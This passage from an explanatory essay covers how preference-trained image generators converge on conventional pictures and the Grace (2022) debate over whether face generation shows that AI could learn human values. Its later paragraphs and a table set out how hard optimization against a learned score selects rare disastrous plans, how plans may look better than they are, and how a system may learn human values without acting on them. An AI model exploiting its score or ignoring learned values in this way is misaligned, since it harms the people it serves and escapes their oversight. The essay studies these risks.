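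They stress that the models do what their objective rewards, so none of this is a technical failure. The problem comes from how people build the objective. HPSv3's developers used only pairs of pictures with very high agreement among raters, which removes most of the cases where tastes differ. Guo and colleagues describe the result as alignment to an imaginary average person. The parallel with squared error is loose, since a majority preference isn't an arithmetic mean, but in both cases one target replaces a range of legitimate answers.

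Preference training doesn't always have this effect. Flux Krea, which its developers trained towards their own taste instead of a general standard, followed the unusual requests best among the Flux models. Guo and colleagues found that a preference-trained version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 made more conventional pictures than its base model, but the language model's verdicts on the two didn't differ significantly (p = 0.57). Much of the evidence relies on such verdicts, although they agreed well with human ratings. Nano Banana can produce both polished and deliberately ugly pictures, so a generator doesn't have to sacrifice one ability for the other. DanceFlux's training included a term for matching the caption, but the preference for attractive pictures apparently outweighed it.

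### The dispute over generated faces

Image generators also came up in the debate over whether advanced AI would be safe. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) listed what she saw as gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity. One step in that argument is that human values are fragile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, had argued that an AI whose values lacked just one human component, such as boredom, might create a future that people would find worthless, perhaps a single perfect moment repeated forever.

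Grace replied that one could say the same about faces. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet image generators trained on photographs of people don't leave out noses. Almost none of the faces on a website of generated portraits had an obvious defect, although she once saw one made of neon green goo. She thought a person writing down values from memory might forget a whole component, whereas a system that learns from a lot of data makes small errors, which may be harmless in the case of values.

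Critics in the online discussions that followed objected that she had picked the wrong test. A face generator draws typical examples from the range of human faces. It doesn't look for the image that scores highest on some measure of being a face, a search that would probably produce something grotesque. An AI that pursues a goal does search, they argued, because it compares possible plans and picks the one it rates highest. Its ratings therefore have to be right even for very strange plans, which is much harder than being right about typical ones.

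Suppose a learned score rates plans correctly, except that one plan in a million is disastrous and gets the highest score.

| How the plan is chosen | Chance of the disastrous plan |
|---|---|
| Draw one at random | 0.0001% |
| Draw 1,000 and keep the highest score | 0.1% |
| Draw 1,000,000 and keep the highest score | 63% |
| Search all plans for the highest score | 100% |

Grace's defenders answered that nobody uses image generators this way, because it works badly. They said future systems might plan the way diffusion models draw, by sampling from realistic plans that lead to good results. The critics replied that staying close to typical plans limits how good a plan can be, and that people will want AI to do things nobody has done before.

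Research on image losses supports part of each side's case. Diffusion models learn the range of human faces well enough to produce convincing new ones, which answers the old doubt about whether a machine could learn such a complicated concept from examples. But fixed learned scores have been unreliable when a network is trained only to optimize them, as mode collapse and the failures of feature losses used alone show. Success with faces therefore can't show that a learned measure of human values would stay accurate if an AI searched hard for whatever scored highest on it. The bad images also don't show that useful AI has to search this way, and the dispute is largely about whether it does.

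The comparison with faces also has limits unrelated to sampling. Anyone can judge a face at a glance, but a plan's consequences may take years to appear and may look better than they are. A single bad decision by a powerful system could also do great harm, whereas one bad face in a million does none. Finally, a system might learn what people value and still not act on it.

Blur is easier to detect and explain than the faults caused by most badly chosen objectives. People can see it at a glance. Researchers usually have the true image to compare with the output, and they can calculate in advance what the loss will favour. Under these conditions, several groups found remedies within a year or two of training the first networks. The fault in a steering network is harder to notice because it appears only where a road divides, which is rare. A long-term plan can't be compared with a true answer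 because none exists.

Even in imaging, faults became harder to see as the loss functions improved, because viewers can notice a smoothed texture more easily than an invented blood vessel.
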